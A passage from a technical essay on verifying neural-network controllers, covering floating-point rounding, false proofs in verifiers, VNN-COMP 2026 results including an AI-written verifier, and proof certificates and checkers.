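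(p or q) and (p or not r) and (q or not r)

Larger neurons need more elaborate encodings, but the translation remains exact, so the proof holds for the network that runs. Henzinger and colleagues report that SAT solvers could handle binarised networks of decent size, but that these networks are not very common in practice. An engineer who wants a binarised controller would have to train one that still imitates the reference well enough. Votes might be enough for a controller that outputs a turning advisory, but one that outputs a steering angle would need several output bits.

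### Checking the program itself

One could also verify the network's source code instead of a mathematical model, using a general software verifier that follows floating-point operations as the language standard defines them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight such tools on 912 problems. No tool completed more than 76 correct proofs. ESBMC, run without a model of the mathematical library, reached that number and made no wrong claims. It also found 86 violations and ran out of time or memory on the remaining 750 problems. Henzinger and colleagues had already called verification methods for floating-point arithmetic extremely inefficient.

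Exhaustive evaluation avoids the problem because it runs the real program. When Christensen and colleagues swept every grid point of their tables, the outputs they compared already included rounding. The result carries over to the aircraft only if the flight computer produces the same outputs, so repeating the sweep on that hardware matters. Exhaustive evaluation also requires a program that gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. *TAO* reports that libraries with reproducible results exist, but that they are considerably slower and take considerably more engineering effort.

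### Whether rounding is worth the effort

Many engineers would consider this a minor problem. A sensor may misjudge the distance to an intruder by many feet, whereas float32 rounding changed the example network's output by at most about a millionth. A proof with a one per cent margin should easily cover rounding errors that small. Murray's results give this view some support, since the search found no false certificates for ordinarily trained float32 networks of the usual sizes.

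Jia and Rinard take the opposite position, arguing that a verifier that does not model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively gives no safety guarantee when an adversary can choose the inputs or weights. They also argue that adjusting parameters does not help, because nobody knows how large the error is.

Rounding differs from sensor noise because it changes the function the network computes. Noise changes only the input, and a proof over the whole input region already covers every input that noise can produce. A small rounding error in an early layer can also grow as it passes through later layers. Whether a margin of one per cent is enough therefore depends on ρ, and an engineer who judges it sufficient without calculating ρ is relying on experience with other networks.

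Judging by the times Murray reports for much larger networks, calculating ρ for a small float32 controller should take little compute. If ρ is a few millionths, it barely weakens a claim of ε-equivalence, and the two sides have nothing left to disagree about. The margin argument is safer when the same organisation trains, verifies and deploys the network than when it buys the network from a supplier, because the manipulated networks in Murray's tests had normal-looking accuracy and certificates.

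In float16 or 8-bit arithmetic, rounding error can be as large as the tolerance, so the proof has to account for rounding from the start. So does the proof of a claim with no margin, such as top-1 equivalence at the boundary between two advisories, because even float64 rounding can change the action there.

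## Whether the verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier may contain bugs, and a bug matters more when it affects a report that no counterexample exists. An engineer can check a reported counterexample by running the policy and the reference on it. If the verifier reports that none exists, the engineer has no input to test, and has to trust the verifier, repeat the work with another one, or ask for evidence that a simpler program can check.

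A small programming error can produce a false proof. In the running example, the upper limit on D(x) = f(x) − u(x), the network's output minus the clipped controller's, combines an upper line for the first neuron with a lower line for the second. If a programmer mistakenly uses the lower line for both, then with α = 0 the limit becomes 0 and the verifier reports that f never exceeds u, even though f exceeds u by 0.2 at x = 1.

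A developer could catch this bug by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the results with the computed limits. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition entry, ACT, that does this automatically. But sampling will probably miss a bug that produces a wrong limit only in rare cases.

A second verifier is also less of a safeguard if it shares code with the first, because a bug in that code could lead both to the same false proof. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library from the α,β-CROWN team, and several tools rely on Gurobi.

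### Queries with known answers

Most benchmark sets are poor tests for false proofs. Their designers often remove queries that a quick attack can refute, because those are too easy, and many of the remaining claims are true. If a broken verifier always answered "proved", few of its answers could be refuted. The designers of the competition's transformer set warn that it may not reveal such faults for this reason. The designers of the CIFAR-100 set kept queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to expose false proofs.

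A verifier's answers can be checked on SAT ReLU, a set of networks built from Boolean formulas, because every correct answer is known in advance. But these networks have only one hidden layer, so they cannot expose a bug in how a verifier carries bounds from one hidden layer to the next.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses more varied networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, some with sigmoid or tanh activations. It trains each network to give wrong answers on certain inputs chosen in advance, but correct and robust answers almost everywhere else. The 26 networks contain 206 of these planted counterexamples, which revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

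The planted inputs have to be well hidden, or a verifier would find them before it attempted a proof. In the running example, adding the three-neuron spike from the first section to f, between −1.7001 and −1.6999, could have a similar effect. The difference f − u is zero all around the spike, so an attack that follows the slope of the difference gets no direction toward it.

The competition uses a smaller version, with two networks and 60 queries. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every query had a counterexample, so an answer of "proved" probably meant a bug. A tool could pass by never claiming a proof. In the 2026 description, only some queries have planted counterexamples, so that strategy is less useful. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the set, so the test may not be blind for its own tool, as it is for its rivals' tools.

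### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout. One mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Guessing "proved" still raises the verifier's expected score whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16, even though an error rate close to that would be unacceptable for certifying an aircraft.

When tools disagree, the organisers ask the one that claims a counterexample to produce it. If it is valid, every tool that claimed a proof is wrong. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some designers know the right answers in advance, but the organisers have only said that they will explore using those answers to judge the tools.

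The organisers were lenient in accepting proofs. They credited SobolBox with 204, although it works by sampling inputs, searching for the extremes of the output, and reporting "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

The table gives the results for the main track.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited |
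|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | none listed | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | 998 |
| PyRAT | none listed | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NNV | none listed | 1,028 | 963 |
| Bright | none listed | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | 898 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 | 695 |
| n2v | none listed | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | 955 | 254 | none listed |
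| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | 355 |

The first column of numbers counts as failures both false answers, such as a proof of a claim that another tool refuted, and claimed counterexamples that the tool did not supply or supplied in an invalid form. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof may go unnoticed until the network is in use.

Agate's 955 failures are probably less serious than they look. Its developer, David Shriver, describes it as an early implementation and says that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. The organisers credited it with no counterexamples, so most of its failures are probably corrupted counterexamples. The published totals do not separate false proofs from other failures among NeuralSAT's 94 and nnenum's 58, so readers cannot tell from them which tool is more likely to give a false proof.

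### A verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck came second in the competition with no listed errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, mostly running the model Opus 4.8, and call it "vibe-coded". *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as describing a program in ordinary language, letting a language model write it, and accepting the result with little or no manual review. Wehbe and Bak do not say in the competition report how much of the code they read or how they tested it.

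Bak is also a general chair of the VNN-COMP competition and helped propose several of its benchmark sets. The organisers ran all the tools themselves and published the results and the evaluation platform, so outsiders can repeat the runs.

The tool's clean record on 1,947 proofs would justify 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of its proofs are false, if those proofs were a random sample of its work and the organisers had caught every false one. Neither condition holds. Many of the queries come from earlier competitions with published results, so developers can test against them, and the organisers catch a false proof only when another tool refutes it. Even a rate of 0.15% would be too high for some purposes. If Damour and colleagues extended their Safety Net to all 36.8 million boxes, about 55,000 of the proofs could be false at that rate.

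People usually trust an established verifier because its developers understand the code and others have used it for years. Vibecheck had neither advantage, yet its record was cleaner than those of NeuralSAT and nnenum, which researchers had developed over several years. Human authorship is therefore a weak guarantee, as is a clean record in one competition. Who wrote the tool doesn't matter for counterexamples, and it could also stop mattering for proofs if the tool supplied evidence for each one.

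*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* argues that AI-generated code lacks the evidence that certification requires, and proposes formally verifying the code itself. A network verifier would be difficult to verify this way. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, say that such tools are usually too complex to verify, whether people or machines wrote them. It is easier to check each answer the verifier gives.

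### Certificates for each branch

A verifier that splits a query into cases closes a case when its linear constraints conflict. Farkas' lemma says that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no common solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement. For example:

- x + 2y ≥ 5
- −2x − 4y ≥ −8

Twice the first line plus the second gives 0 ≥ 2, so no x and y satisfy both. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. A solver may need a lot of computation to find them, but anyone can check them with a few multiplications.

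The same method can certify the proof that D never reaches 0.21 in the running example. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two neurons, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 1). The verifier searches for an input at which 0.1h₁ − 0.2h₂ ≥ 0.21 and splits on the first neuron. The table lists the multipliers for each case, with a dash where a constraint does not apply.

| Constraint | First neuron inactive | First neuron active |
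|---|---|---|
| 0.1h₁ − 0.2h₂ ≥ 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| −h₁ ≥ 0 | 0.1 | – |
| x + 1 − h₁ ≥ 0 | – | 0.1 |
| h₂ ≥ 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| h₂ − x + 1 ≥ 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0 ≥ 0.21 | 0.2 ≥ 0.21 |

Both sums are impossible, so D never reaches 0.21. A separate program, the proof checker, goes through the tree of cases and confirms that

1. every split covers both states of the neuron
2. every constraint comes from the query, from a split on the path to that case, or from a tightened limit that has its own certificate
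3. the multipliers are non-negative and the sum is impossible

The checker doesn't have to decide which neuron to split or search for the multipliers, so it can be much smaller than the verifier.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. The simplex method produces the multipliers as a by-product. When it cannot bring a variable back within its limits, the equation that shows this is a combination of the original equations, and the multipliers are the factors in that combination.

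In their tests, the check failed at only 77 of the tree's end points, or leaves, where the recorded multipliers did not yield a contradiction. They suspect numerical instability was the cause. A failed check does not make the claim false. An engineer could pass the constraints at that leaf to a solver that uses exact fractions. A more serious gap is that Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording the proof. If the simplification dropped an input that violates the claim, the proof would still pass the check.

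### The cost of a proof

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, so the query contains about 305 equations. The certificate for each leaf of the proof needs only one multiplier per equation, because the checker can work out the multipliers for the variables' upper and lower limits from the signs of the remaining terms. At eight bytes per multiplier, a leaf would take about 2.4 kB and a proof with a million leaves about 2.4 GB, plus the certificates for tightened limits. Comparing two such networks doubles the size of each leaf.

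Checking a leaf takes about as many multiplications as evaluating the network once, since the checker goes through all of the roughly 13,000 weights. Checking a million leaves might take seconds in ordinary arithmetic, though exact fractions would be slower. The number of leaves matters most, so a method that needs fewer splits, such as bounding the difference directly, would also shorten the proof.

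The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors and do not use the simplex method, but their slopes can also serve as certificates. For example, when the first neuron is active, the multipliers for h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ − x + 1 ≥ 0 are 0.2(1 − α) and 0.2α, where α = 0.5 is the slope that branch and bound used for the same case. A verifier could save its slopes for each leaf, and a checker could use them to recompute the limit.

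TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes checkers for certificates from CROWN and α,β-CROWN. The *Verification* chapter of its guide distinguishes checking such a certificate inside Lean from running an external tool and importing its answer, and only a checked certificate can support a theorem.

Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof from every tool that returns "proved". They cite *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher and colleagues, 2025) and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026).

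### Verifying the checker

The checker is also a program, so it can have errors of its own. Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It could therefore accept a contradiction that exists only because of rounding.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a separate checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. They used Imandra to prove that a query has no solution if the checker has a valid certificate for it. Marabou's multipliers must first be converted to a different form, and Desmartin and colleagues justify that conversion with a proof on paper. A mistake there should be harmless, since the verified part of the checker would reject a certificate that does not produce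 a contradiction.

Verifying a program guarantees only the statement its developers proved about it. Murray's false certificates came from a formally verified certifier whose guarantee covers real-number arithmetic, not floating-point arithmetic.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker confirms that a query has no solution, but not that it is the right query. Suppose an engineer checking ε-equivalence between the network's output y and the reference's output r writes "y − r > ε and r − y > ε", where the "and" should be "or". Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2ε, so the query has no solution whatever the network does. The checker correctly accepts the certificate, even if the two outputs differ by more than ε.

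An engineer can guard against this by also submitting a claim known to be false. For f and the clipped controller, a query with ε = 0.1 should return a counterexample. If it returns a proof, the query or the verifier has an error.

That test would not reveal every error in the encoding of the reference. In the LinearizeNN set, the linear reference is an extra layer in the network file. If a coefficient in that layer were wrong, a proof would establish agreement with a controller that nobody had certified. Engineers can compare the encoded reference with the original on many inputs. They can check every entry of a lookup table, but only a sample of states for a predictive controller.

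Parsing the query can also introduce errors. Version 1.0 of the competition's query language had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser. The parsers differed in subtle ways, so two tools could interpret the same file as different claims.

Units are another source of error. Engineers often rescale a network's inputs before training, so a state of 2 might become an input of 1. If the network in the running example takes unscaled inputs but the query limits x to [−1, 1], the proof covers only half the intended range. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the gap between a requirement in physical terms and a property of the network's own inputs, and they developed a tool to bridge it.

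The engineer also has to show that the verified network is the one on board. If the aircraft loads the same file, matching checksums show that the weights have not changed. But engineers often convert the file for a particular processor or compress it before deployment, and then the checksums no longer match. Even if the file is identical, the software that runs it may have errors, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that a proof about the network cannot rule these out. The competition's organisers have seen some tools report outputs for their counterexamples that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed from the same network file.

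When the inputs are few enough to enumerate, testing every one on the flight computer avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to encode the network or the table for a solver. The engineer still has to check that the test covers the right inputs, but the test program is a loop and a comparison, short enough to read in full.
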